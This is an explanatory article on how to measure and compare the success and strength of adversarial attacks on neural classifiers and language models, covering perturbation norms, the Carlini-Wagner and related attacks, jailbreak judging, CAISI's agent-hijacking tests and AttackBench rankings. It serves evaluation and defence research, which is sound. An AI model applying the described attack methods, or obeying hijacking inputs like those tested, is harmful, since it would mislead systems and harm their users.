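# Measuring and displaying how well adversarial attacks fool the neural models in a deployed cognitive system

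## Cognitive systems and adversarial inputs

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a neural network gives a wrong output. In the standard case, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a network trained to recognise objects, which labelled the original correctly, labels the altered version as something else. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, did this with photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection in 1,000 classes, by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. This shifts a colour value by one level out of 256.

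The weakness is older than today's networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, who wrote *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trace it back through the spam filters that researchers defeated in 2004. In 2013 Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found a general way to compute such changes for neural networks. NIST's name for the whole family is evasion attacks: the attacker leaves the finished model alone and tampers only with what goes into it. (Tampering with the training data is a different business, called poisoning.)

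An engineer who runs a deployed system needs to know how well a given adversarial attack works on a given model, and whether the attack still matters when that model is part of a larger system.

### From request to answer

IBM uses the term "cognitive system". *The Era of Cognitive Systems* (High, 2012) defines such systems as "applying human-like characteristics to conveying and manipulating ideas", which is more promotional than technical. In practice, the term refers to a system that answers questions or supports decisions by passing each request through one or more trained models. The system's pipeline is the sequence of steps from the raw input to the answer or action.

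IBM's own example is Watson. *Building Watson* (2010), by Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, describes an attempt to match human champions in real time at the American television quiz Jeopardy. High works through one of the quiz's clues, which asks for the name of an explorer: in May 1898, Portugal celebrated the 400th anniversary of this explorer's arrival in India. The pipeline first parses the clue into its main features, which are an explorer, an arrival, India and a date 400 years before 1898. It then searches its corpus, the documents it can draw on, for passages that might contain an answer. One passage records that Vasco da Gama landed at Kappad Beach on 27 May 1498.

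Hundreds of algorithms then score each candidate passage against the clue. One matches words and synonyms ("landed" for "arrival"), another does the arithmetic on dates, and another checks that Kappad Beach is in India. A statistical model weights the scores by how reliable each algorithm proved during training and combines them into a level of confidence in each candidate. The system answers with the candidate that has the highest confidence. According to High, a single question can involve hundreds of possible answers and hundreds of thousands of scores.

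*Quantifying vulnerabilities of deep learning computing systems to adversarial perturbations*, an IBM patent on measuring and displaying the effects of attacks, mentions vehicle safety systems that classify camera images and pass the result to automatic brakes. Suppose the camera faces a stop sign. Preprocessing resizes the frame to the classifier's input size and scales every colour value to between 0 and 1. Inception v3, a classifier used repeatedly in experiments on these attacks, takes 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The classifier uses these numbers to compute a score for each class. If "stop sign" has the highest score, the pipeline sends a signal to the brakes.

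Engineers now build many systems of this kind on large language models, which are neural networks trained to continue text. Vassilev's slides on chatbots in companies show a typical arrangement, in which an orchestration library connects the language model to documents, databases, the web, and outside applications that send email or perform calculations. Like Watson, such a system can retrieve passages before it answers, but one model replaces Watson's hundreds of scoring algorithms. That model processes the question, evaluates the passages and writes the reply. In March 2025, however, Vassilev and colleagues judged that predictive models, which classify or forecast, still dominated industrial use.

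### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

A logit is the raw score that a classifier gives a class. A final step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, a hypothetical classifier with three classes might give a photograph of a dog logits of 5 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for frog, which become probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. If an attacker alters the photograph so that the logits move to 4, 4.5 and 1, the probabilities become 37.1%, 61.1% and 1.8%, and the classifier outputs "cat".

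The attacker's change is the perturbation, and the altered photograph is an adversarial example because the classifier gets it wrong. "Dog" is the true label. If the attacker wanted "cat" specifically, "cat" is the target label and the attack is targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class and is therefore easier. In *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) write x₀ for the original image, δ for the perturbation, x′ = x₀ + δ for the adversarial example, t₀ for the true label and t for the target label.

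How the attacker finds δ depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, by NIST's definition, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers are so well placed, but evaluators make the assumption in order to test a model against the worst case. In a black-box attack the attacker can at most send inputs and read outputs, sometimes with a score for every class and sometimes with only the winning label. Even so, according to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. (IBM's patent describes the black-box attacker as lacking access to the endpoints of a secure transaction. That wording suits network security better than it suits classifiers, and NIST's is the one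 to use.)

A transfer attack does not require access to the target model. The attacker trains or borrows a substitute model, builds adversarial examples on it with full access, and reuses them on the target. This often works because different models tend to share weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner regard the white-box assumption as realistic because an attacker without access to the target can often use a substitute.

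### The size of a perturbation

The literature commonly defines a "small" perturbation using one of four norms, each of which reduces the perturbation to a single number. For example, in a grey image of four pixels with values between 0 and 1, the perturbation δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) raises the first pixel by 0.3, lowers the third by 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged.

The l0 norm counts the pixels that changed, here 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but everybody calls it one.) The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.4. Apart from l0, these are all cases of one formula, in which p is 1, 2 or, in the limit, infinity:

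‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The choice of norm can determine which of two perturbations is smaller, as it does for the one above and one that moves every pixel by 0.25.

| Norm | (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | 2 | 4 |
| l1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| l2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The concentrated perturbation is smaller under the l0 and l1 norms, the spread-out one is smaller under l-infinity, and the two are equal under l2. A perturbation budget, the largest perturbation that an evaluator allows an attack, is therefore meaningful only if the evaluator specifies the norm.

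Differences in two conventions can also make norms hard to compare between papers. Some authors scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, and the larger scale multiplies every norm except l0 by 255. The l0 norm can also differ because a colour pixel holds three values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its values has changed, while an earlier attack that they compare with their own counts each value separately, so one altered pixel can count as three.

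### Four attacks that recur

The iterative fast gradient sign method is the crudest and fastest of the four. At each step, it calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would bring the model's output closer to the target label, and moves every pixel a small fixed amount in that direction. It then clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than a set limit, which caps the l-infinity norm of the perturbation. It does not search for the smallest perturbation that would succeed.

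The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the perturbation, usually measured as the squared l2 norm, plus a weighted loss that measures how far the target label is from being the top prediction. The loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. In the example of the dog, with "cat" as the target, that gap is 5 − 3 = 2 before the attack and 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 after it. The loss stops falling once the gap reaches −κ, where κ is a confidence setting that the attacker chooses. With κ at 0, raising the cat's logit above the dog's does not reduce the loss further. With κ at 1, the value that Xu and colleagues used in 2019, the loss keeps falling until the cat's logit leads by a full point, so a lead of half a point is not enough. Carlini and Wagner tried seven forms of this loss and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst.

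*EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) keeps the loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack but penalises the perturbation with a mixture of its l1 norm and squared l2 norm. Because of the l1 term, the algorithm resets any pixel whose change falls below a threshold to its original value, so the perturbation affects fewer pixels. Setting the weight on the l1 term to zero gives Carlini and Wagner's formula.

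The structured attack applies the same idea to whole patches of the image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divide the image into blocks, measure the l2 norm of the perturbation inside each block, and add the sum of those norms to what the attack minimises. This tends to leave entire blocks unperturbed. A separate cap on the l-infinity norm prevents the attack from compensating with large changes to the few pixels it still perturbs. In one example, where the classifier is made to label an ostrich as a unicycle, the Carlini-Wagner perturbation touches almost every block, while the structured one is concentrated where the frame of a unicycle would be. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) offers a single method that can concentrate a perturbation on individual values, on pixels or on groups of neighbouring pixels.

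### The patent and the gap it names

IBM filed its patent on 8 March 2019, and the US patent office granted it on 18 January 2022. The inventors are Sijia Liu, Quanfu Fan, Chuang Gan and Dakuo Wang. The first three also wrote the 2019 paper on activation promotion and suppression, together with Kaidi Xu and others at Northeastern University and IBM, and the patent and paper use the same central measures. Liu and Fan were also among the inventors of the structured attack, which is relevant because that attack does best on the team's own scores.

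Engineers commonly harden a model through adversarial training, in which they make adversarial examples, label them correctly, and train the model on them. The patent's inventors state that there was no way to measure how different perturbations affect a model, so engineers had no good basis for choosing which examples to make. The inventors add that no one could identify which parts of an input do the most damage when an attacker perturbs them.

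This claim is too strong if taken literally, because Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had published adversarial saliency maps in 2016, which rate the pixels of an image by their influence on the classification. Xu and colleagues discuss these maps in the 2019 paper and describe the gap better with a narrower criticism, that the maps overlook how pixels act together and treat each colour channel separately. To fill this gap, IBM proposes scoring each region of a perturbation by its effect on the logits, drawing the scores over a heat map of the image, and using the result to choose new training examples.

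The patent describes Watson's question-answering pipeline at length and suggests, for instance, that a trained model in such a pipeline might classify the word "truck" in a request as a vehicle. Its experiments, however, cover only images, with 500 adversarial inputs made with the four attacks above on two classifiers, ResNet and Inception. The paper uses 5,000 adversarial images for the comparable analysis. Evidence about question answering therefore has to come from other work. The method may not carry over to text, because words cannot be changed by small numerical amounts as pixel values can. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an adversarial text must also respect the meaning of the original.

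### Senses of "effective"

Xu and colleagues observe that researchers usually judge an attack's effectiveness by how often it succeeds and how large a perturbation it needs, measured in some norm. An attack can do well on the first measure and badly on the second, since with no limit on its perturbation it could replace an image of a dog with one of a cat. Neither measure shows why a particular attack worked. To find out, an engineer can examine the logits to see whether the perturbation mainly lowered the true label's score or raised the target's, the image to see which regions produced the effect, or the network's internals to see which units and layers propagated the error.

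Question answering needs its own definition of a successful attack, because some changes to a question should change the answer, and a model that gives the same answer regardless is also wrong. The owner of a cognitive system may care less about any single model than about system-level success, which is the attacker's success against the whole pipeline, such as when a car does not brake or a quiz machine names the wrong explorer. Another question is whether displays help engineers diagnose a model better.

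## Attack success: when a model counts as fooled

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that fool the model under stated conditions. If an attack makes a classifier mislabel 300 photographs out of 1,000, its success rate is 30%. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, points out that some papers call the same measure the fooling rate or the error rate. The rate depends on which attempts are included and what counts as fooling the model, but papers often leave those decisions unstated. Two evaluators who decide differently can report very different rates for the same attack on the same model.

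### Inputs the model already got wrong

Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly. An attack then makes it mislabel 400 of those 800, and the other 200 stay wrong. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define the success rate as the share of all adversarial images that the model misclassifies, which here is 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. *SAIPAS* counts only the images that the model classified correctly without the attack:

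success rate = (inputs right before the attack and wrong after it) ÷ (inputs right before the attack)

This gives 400 out of 800, or 50%. The choice between the two definitions matters most when the attack is weak. An attack that does nothing scores 20% on the first and 0% on the second.

The first definition is 100% minus robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. It shows how badly the model does under attack but is a poor measure of how much error the attack caused. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the iterative fast gradient sign method scores 36.5% against VGG-16, an ordinary network, and a stronger attack called RAP scores 87.8%. Against an adversarially trained network, the same two attacks score 39.7% and 42.9%. This is probably because the network misclassified more than a third of the images before any attack, so most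 of both scores is error that the attacks did not cause.

*SoundBreak* (2026), which alters the soundtracks of videos to mislead models that answer questions about them, counts an attack as successful only if the model answered correctly before it. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does the same because the detectors it compares differ in how many errors they make without an attack.

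Under that rule, each model has its own set of eligible inputs, so differences between models' results can reflect differences between those sets. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping only the inputs that every system under comparison gets right, which leaves a sample of easy images. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) applied the same filter with seven models and kept 19,025 images, about 38% of ImageNet's validation set.

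Even among those 19,025 images, random draws of 1,000 produced success rates for transfer attacks that differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. The researchers also tried ordinary distortions, such as random noise and contrast changes, under the same size limit as the attacks. These changed the label that at least one of the seven models gave to 9,615 of the images, about half. Without testing plain noise of the same size, an evaluator cannot know how many of the successes required an attack.

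### Any wrong label, or a particular one

Wang, Zheng and colleagues measured how much harder a targeted transfer attack is than an untargeted one. They built adversarial examples on one network, ResNet-50, and tried them on three others with the same cap on the perturbation. The strongest of the seven attacks they tested averaged 71.9% when any wrong label would do and 11.7% when the label had to be the target. On ResNet-50 itself it scored almost 100% both ways. (The cap matters too, since, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns, an attack can do well at one perturbation budget and poorly at another.)

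In many of the extra successes in untargeted tests, the model's wrong label is close to the correct one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred from one model to another. In 71% of cases, the wrong label was already among the model's five most likely labels for the unaltered image. Of the examples made from pictures of canines, about 84% were labelled as another canine. Random mislabelling would have produced only about 13%, since 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are canines.

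Whether confusing two breeds of terrier should count as a successful attack depends on what the system does with the label. If the label controls a car's brakes, the engineer needs to know how often the attack makes the model label a stop sign as something the car won't stop for. An untargeted success rate over 1,000 classes counts every wrong label, so it is at best a loose upper limit on that figure for the attack tested.

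### The number of tries

An image classifier normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so repeating an identical attempt gains nothing. An evaluation can still allow further attempts that differ from the first. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, for example, let a failed attack restart with a different target label, up to five times per image. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one try and succeed on another.

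How much repeating an attack raises its success rate depends on how the chance of success varies across inputs. If the attack has a 5% chance of success on every input at each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries on an input is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If the attack always works on 5% of inputs and never on the rest, the success rate after 50 tries is still 5%. A test with one try per input cannot distinguish these cases.

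| How a 5% one-try rate arises | At least one success in 50 tries | Success in all 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Every input has a 5% chance per try | 92% | practically 0% |
| Chances vary between inputs and average 5% | 72% | practically 0% |
| 5% of inputs always succeed, the rest never | 5% | 5% |

The middle row assumes that chances of success follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19, so most inputs have a chance below 5% and a few have a much higher one. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta distribution to test results to predict the success rate over more tries. The last column follows the stricter rule in *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts an attack only if it works every time. The first column matters to an attacker who can retry easily, and the second matters to one who gets a single chance.

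Real attacks seem to fall between the extremes. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST. CAISI attacked an agent, a language model that can send email and run programs for its user, to try to make it carry out five harmful or unauthorised tasks. The average success rate was 57% with one try per attack and 80% with 25. If every try had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so some of the attacks must have had very little chance on any try.

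There is also a good reason to count the best of many tries when testing a defence. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends running several attacks and counting the model as fooled on an input if any of them succeeds, since a real attacker would use whichever worked. When comparing two attacks, though, this rule favours the one with more tries.

### Who or what judges success

Code can check whether a classifier's label matches the true label, but when a language model writes free text, someone has to read the reply and decide whether the attack succeeded. Most evidence on how well such judging works comes from studies of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chat model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. These studies produce too many replies for people to read, so another language model usually judges them.

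A judge can miss real successes, and it can flag failures as successes. The reported rate then averages out at:

reported rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 10% of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate is 10%, the reported rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, or 18%, and half of the reported successes are false alarms. If the true rate is 90%, the reported rate is too low, at 82%.

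*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reverses the calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The formula subtracts the false-alarm rate from the reported rate and divides the result by the difference between the catch rate and the false-alarm rate: (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.10. An evaluator must first estimate the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate on a sample that people have labelled.

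Real judges are often worse than the one in this example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human majority votes on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the job caught 97.4% of real successes, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were real successes (its precision). Three general chat models had a precision between 81% and 94% but caught between 6% and 65% of real successes. The same replies would therefore yield very different success rates depending on the judge.

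The paper recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false alarms but doesn't account for successes the judge missed. In the worked example, it gives 18% × 0.5 = 9%, which is close to the true rate. But with a judge that catches only 6% of successes, an attack that works half the time would have a corrected rate of 3%. Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects for both errors and is the better choice when the evaluator can estimate their rates.

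Judge errors inflate the reported success rate more when an attack gets more tries. Suppose an attack never works, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of failed tries as successes. If these errors are independent and one flagged reply counts as a success, 50 tries produce a reported success rate of about 40%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a real case. The attack with the highest reported rate drew up to 10,000 replies per request, but after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision, it had the lowest rate of the attacks compared.

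The paper's main finding, from 6,642 human labels, is that judges do little better than chance, but this applies to doubtful cases. The researchers asked people to label only replies that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals, the easiest replies to judge. Accuracy over all replies would therefore be higher.

### Conditions for comparing two rates

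Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw these problems together into a general argument about when a difference between success rates means anything. The authors work at Microsoft, and their examples are jailbreaks. In outline:

1. To call one attack better than another, or one system safer, is to make a claim that goes beyond the attempts in the test.
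2. A success rate supports such a claim only as an estimate of a probability of success, and a threat model defines that probability.
3. Two rates are comparable only if it makes sense to compare the probabilities they estimate. The authors call this conceptual coherence.
4. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its own probability.

Medicine offers an example of the first premise. If 65% of patients on a new drug survive three years and 40% of patients on the old one do, nobody disputes the figures for those patients. The claim that the new drug is better concerns future patients, so it needs more support. Medicine also illustrates the third premise, since two-year survival on one drug can't be fairly compared with three-year survival on another, however many patients are enrolled.

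In the second premise, a threat model has three parts. The criterion of success is what a perfect judge would count as a success. The distribution of goals, for jailbreaks, covers the harmful requests that attackers might make. The conditions include the attacker's access and resources. The evaluator must also decide how to combine several tries at the same goal into one verdict.

Chouldechova and colleagues then give examples of invalid published comparisons. In 2023 Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for an established one. They drew 392 responses to each prompt for their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, but drew only one response for the established method. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two rates estimate different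 things.

To find out how much the extra tries contributed, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 prompts on two sizes of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta. The original method had varied the settings that control how randomly the model chooses its words. Chouldechova's team drew 49 responses to each prompt at each of 49 settings, about 240,000 responses per model. On the larger model, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the most random settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose as randomness increased.

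At more random settings, the chance of success fell for many prompts, but more prompts moved from practically no chance to a small one, and the average barely changed. Over 49 tries, however, a prompt with a 3% chance per try has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Most of the settings' apparent power on this model therefore came from counting the best of many tries. On the smaller model, the single-response success rate rose more clearly with randomness, so the settings themselves explain part of the effect there.

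The team also tested the smaller model on 160 prompts from a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods. Sending each prompt unaltered 50 times produced at least one success on 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 methods had a published rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a new method that takes the best of 50 tries should at least beat 50 repetitions of the unaltered prompt.

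The fourth premise can fail because of the inputs or the judge. Ten of those 160 prompts were supposed to request political activities that OpenAI's usage policy forbade. Chouldechova and colleagues checked them against the policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that did not violate it. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

A judge's reported success rates can mislead even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet it reports 60% for the first and 46% for the second. This happens if it correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first system, but 76% and 16% on the second. Correcting both rates with one shared pair of error rates will not remove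 the gap. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem in detail. The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. In a published study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

The argument is sound, but evaluators can seldom satisfy the second premise. Nobody knows the distribution of requests that future attackers will make, or of photographs they will alter, so evaluators must partly assume the probability, which is tolerable if they state their assumptions. For image classifiers, the fourth premise is easier to satisfy because checking a label is simple. The third is no easier, because targeted and untargeted rates, or rates from one try and from five, are no more comparable for photographs than for chat models.

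### How precise a rate is

A rate from a small test is also uncertain in the ordinary statistical way. Chouldechova and colleagues used 100 prompts for their main experiment, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues normally used 500 inputs. For *k* successes on *n* inputs, a good approximate 95% confidence interval starts from an adjusted rate, p = (k + 1.92) ÷ (n + 3.84), and runs from

p − 1.96 √(p(1 − p) ÷ (n + 3.84)) to p + 1.96 √(p(1 − p) ÷ (n + 3.84))

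The confidence interval for the success rate runs from 12% to 27% with 18 successes on 100 inputs, and from 16% to 21% with 180 successes on 1,000. The inputs must be separate, because collecting 49 responses to each of 100 prompts still tests only 100 prompts.

This interval does not account for errors by the judge. If the 18% came from the judge in the earlier example, the true rate was 10%, which lies outside both intervals. A larger test would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues give a wider interval that allows for judge error. Suppose people had labelled 100 real successes and 100 failures, and the judge had been right on 90 of each. For 18 reported successes on 100 inputs, the interval runs from 0% to 22%, so a test of this size could not show that the attack works at all.

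### The case for reporting success rates anyway

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt tests meant only to show that a failure is possible, since one example is enough for that. An engineer who has just changed a model cannot tell from one remaining failure whether the change helped. Rerunning the same attacks on the same inputs shows this, provided the judge's errors have not changed too. A success rate is easy to compute, and some differences between rates are too large for sampling error to explain.

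In CAISI's tests, the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had not used to develop it. Comparing these rates shows more plainly than a list of individual failures would that the earlier test had understated the risk. CAISI considers the overall rate useful but recommends also reporting the rate for each task, because its 57% average covered both sending an innocuous email to a stranger and stealing a user's files.

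Success rates are thus most dependable within a single experiment, and least so when a reader lines up figures from different papers. For anybody else to use a rate, its authors need to state:

- which version of the model or system they attacked, and what access the attacker had;
- how many inputs they used, how they chose them, and how often the model was wrong on them before the attack;
- whether they excluded those earlier errors;
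- what counted as success: any wrong label, a target label, or a written rule for free text;
- the perturbation budget and its norm, where the attack has one;
- how many tries each input received, including restarts and changes of target, and whether one success was enough;
- who or what judged the results, with its error rates on human-labelled outputs for each model and attack compared;
- a confidence interval that allows for the judge's errors as well as the number of inputs.

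## Attack strength: how small a change is enough

An attack's success rate at a single perturbation budget doesn't show whether a smaller perturbation would also work. For example, an attack that can shift each pixel by up to 8 colour levels out of 255 might fool the classifier on every image, but a shift of one level might have been enough. Evaluators therefore also measure an attack's strength, meaning how small a perturbation it needs.

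*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks into two families. A fixed-budget attack looks for the perturbation δ, within a size limit ε, that pushes the model furthest towards a wrong answer. It minimises a loss that is low when the model is wrong, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation, measured by ‖δ‖ₚ, that makes the model wrong. Of the attacks in IBM's experiments, the iterative fast gradient sign method is a fixed-budget attack, and the Carlini-Wagner attack and EAD are minimum-norm attacks.

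Researchers usually report a success rate for attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, and a mean or median perturbation size for attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model. A reader who sees a 62% success rate at a budget of 8/255 for one attack and a median perturbation size of 0.4 for another cannot tell which is stronger.

### The security curve

Both kinds of figure can come from one list of the smallest perturbations with which the attack fooled the model on each input. The table shows these lists for two invented attacks on ten images. The model misclassified image 1 before any attack, so its entry is 0 in both.

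| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 4.0 | none found | 4.0 |

The success rate at budget ε is the share of entries no larger than ε. This counts image 1 as a success, as in the broader of the two definitions of success rate. At a budget of 0.5, attack A succeeds on 40% of the images and B on 10%. At a budget of 1, A still succeeds on 40%, and B on 60%. The median perturbation size is the budget at which an attack fools the model on half the images, which is 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B. So B is stronger by median and by success rate at a budget of 1, but weaker by success rate at a budget of 0.5.

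A security curve plots robust accuracy against the attack budget, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose a single budget. The curve starts at the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy without any attack), which is 90% here, and falls faster for a stronger attack. Attack A's curve drops to 60% at a budget of 0.5 and then stays flat until 1.1. Attack B's curve starts to fall later but is down to 40% at 0.9.

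Curves also cross in real tests. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested transfer attacks on ImageNet photographs at a range of budgets. Most of the attacks gained from a larger budget at about the same rate, but four did poorly at small budgets and overtook the others at large ones. Those four are meant to change what the image appears to contain, which requires a larger perturbation. On a photograph of a dam, an ordinary attack needed only a small budget to get the label "groyne", a similar-looking structure. One of the four needed a much larger budget, and its perturbation contained visible bubbles, which the model labelled as bubbles.

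The area under the security curve reduces it to one number. Writing ρ(ε) for robust accuracy at budget ε, the area up to a largest budget ε₀ is

area = ∫ ρ(ε) dε, from 0 to ε₀

A simpler way to compute the area is to average the entries in the list, counting each failure and each entry above ε₀ as ε₀. With ε₀ = 4, attack A's entries add up to 18 and its area is 1.8. B's area is 1.41. A smaller area means a stronger attack.

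### How AttackBench ranks attacks

Areas under the accuracy curve are hard to compare across models, because the curve starts higher for a model with high clean accuracy and reaches zero at a larger perturbation for a robust one. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, which puts attacks on a common scale in five steps.

Of the nine models chosen, five classify CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and four classify ImageNet. One model in each group has no defence. The rest have defences of several kinds, mostly adversarial training.

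Second, they ran every attack on every model, with a limit of 2,000 passes through the network per image. A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes with each pixel value. Papers often limit the number of steps instead, but one step may take two passes in one attack and many more in another. When an attack reaches the limit, AttackBench gives it correct predictions and zero gradients, so its code keeps running without making progress. AttackBench also records the smallest successful perturbation found at any point in the run, since some programs return only their last attempt.

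A fixed-budget attack does not minimize the perturbation, so AttackBench searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. It runs the attack at one budget, doubles the budget after a failure or halves it after a success, and then narrows the range between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked. It runs ten trials, which together must fit within the 2,000 passes.

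Third, AttackBench assembles a best attack input by input, by taking the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. In the table above, with only two attacks, this is the last column. The largest budget ε₀ is the point at which the best attack has brought robust accuracy to zero, here 4, and the best attack's area is 1.2. Each real attack then receives a local optimality score:

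local optimality = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − attack's area) ÷ (clean accuracy × ε₀ − best attack's area)

Multiplying clean accuracy by ε₀ gives the area of a box, 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 in the example. An attack that never fooled the model on a correctly classified image would have the whole box under its curve and score 0. Attack A scores (3.6 − 1.8) ÷ (3.6 − 1.2) = 0.75, and B scores 0.91. An attack that matched the best one on every image would score 1.

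The printed formula uses ρ(ε₀), robust accuracy at the largest budget, where the version above uses clean accuracy. This must be a mistake. The best attack's robust accuracy at ε₀ is zero by definition, so the box would have no area and attack A would score 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 on a scale that is supposed to end at 1. Weaker attacks would also score higher than stronger ones. The surrounding text describes the box in terms of clean accuracy, and so does the worked figure in the version that Cinà and colleagues published in 2025, which marks a clean accuracy of 95% and a largest budget of 2.5.

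An attack's global optimality is its average local optimality over the models in a group. AttackBench ranks the attacks for each norm by this average.

The score has two weaknesses. First, it compares an attack with the best of those tested, which is an unknown distance from the true optimum, so a new attack can lower the other attacks' scores. Second, a single image that is hard to attack can change the score substantially. If image 10 had needed a perturbation of 40 from either attack, ε₀ would be 40, the box would be ten times as large, and attack A would score 0.98 without having improved on any image. Rankings on one model are therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between scores, or than comparisons of scores across models.

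### Weak attacks and faulty code

AttackBench covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, because several libraries have their own version of the same attack. No implementation reached a global optimality of 100%. On CIFAR-10, the top score ranged from 92.9% under the l2 norm to 98.4% under l0. An evaluator who runs only one attack, even the best, will therefore overstate how large a perturbation some images need.

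The attacks that IBM's team used had mixed results in Cinà and colleagues' ranking. The iterative fast gradient sign method came third under l-infinity on CIFAR-10, with 94.6%, a respectable result for the crudest of these attacks. EAD came fifth under l1 with 70%, and the Carlini-Wagner attack did not make the top five under l2. Carlini-Wagner normally repeats a run of thousands of steps several times, and the researchers had to shorten it to fit their limit, so the ranking reflects speed as well as strength.

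Some of the largest differences were between versions of the same attack. APGD is a fixed-budget attack that adjusts its own step size. Its original code has a global optimality of 90.9% under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox library scores about 26%. That version still fools the models on 98.8% of images when perturbation size is unlimited.

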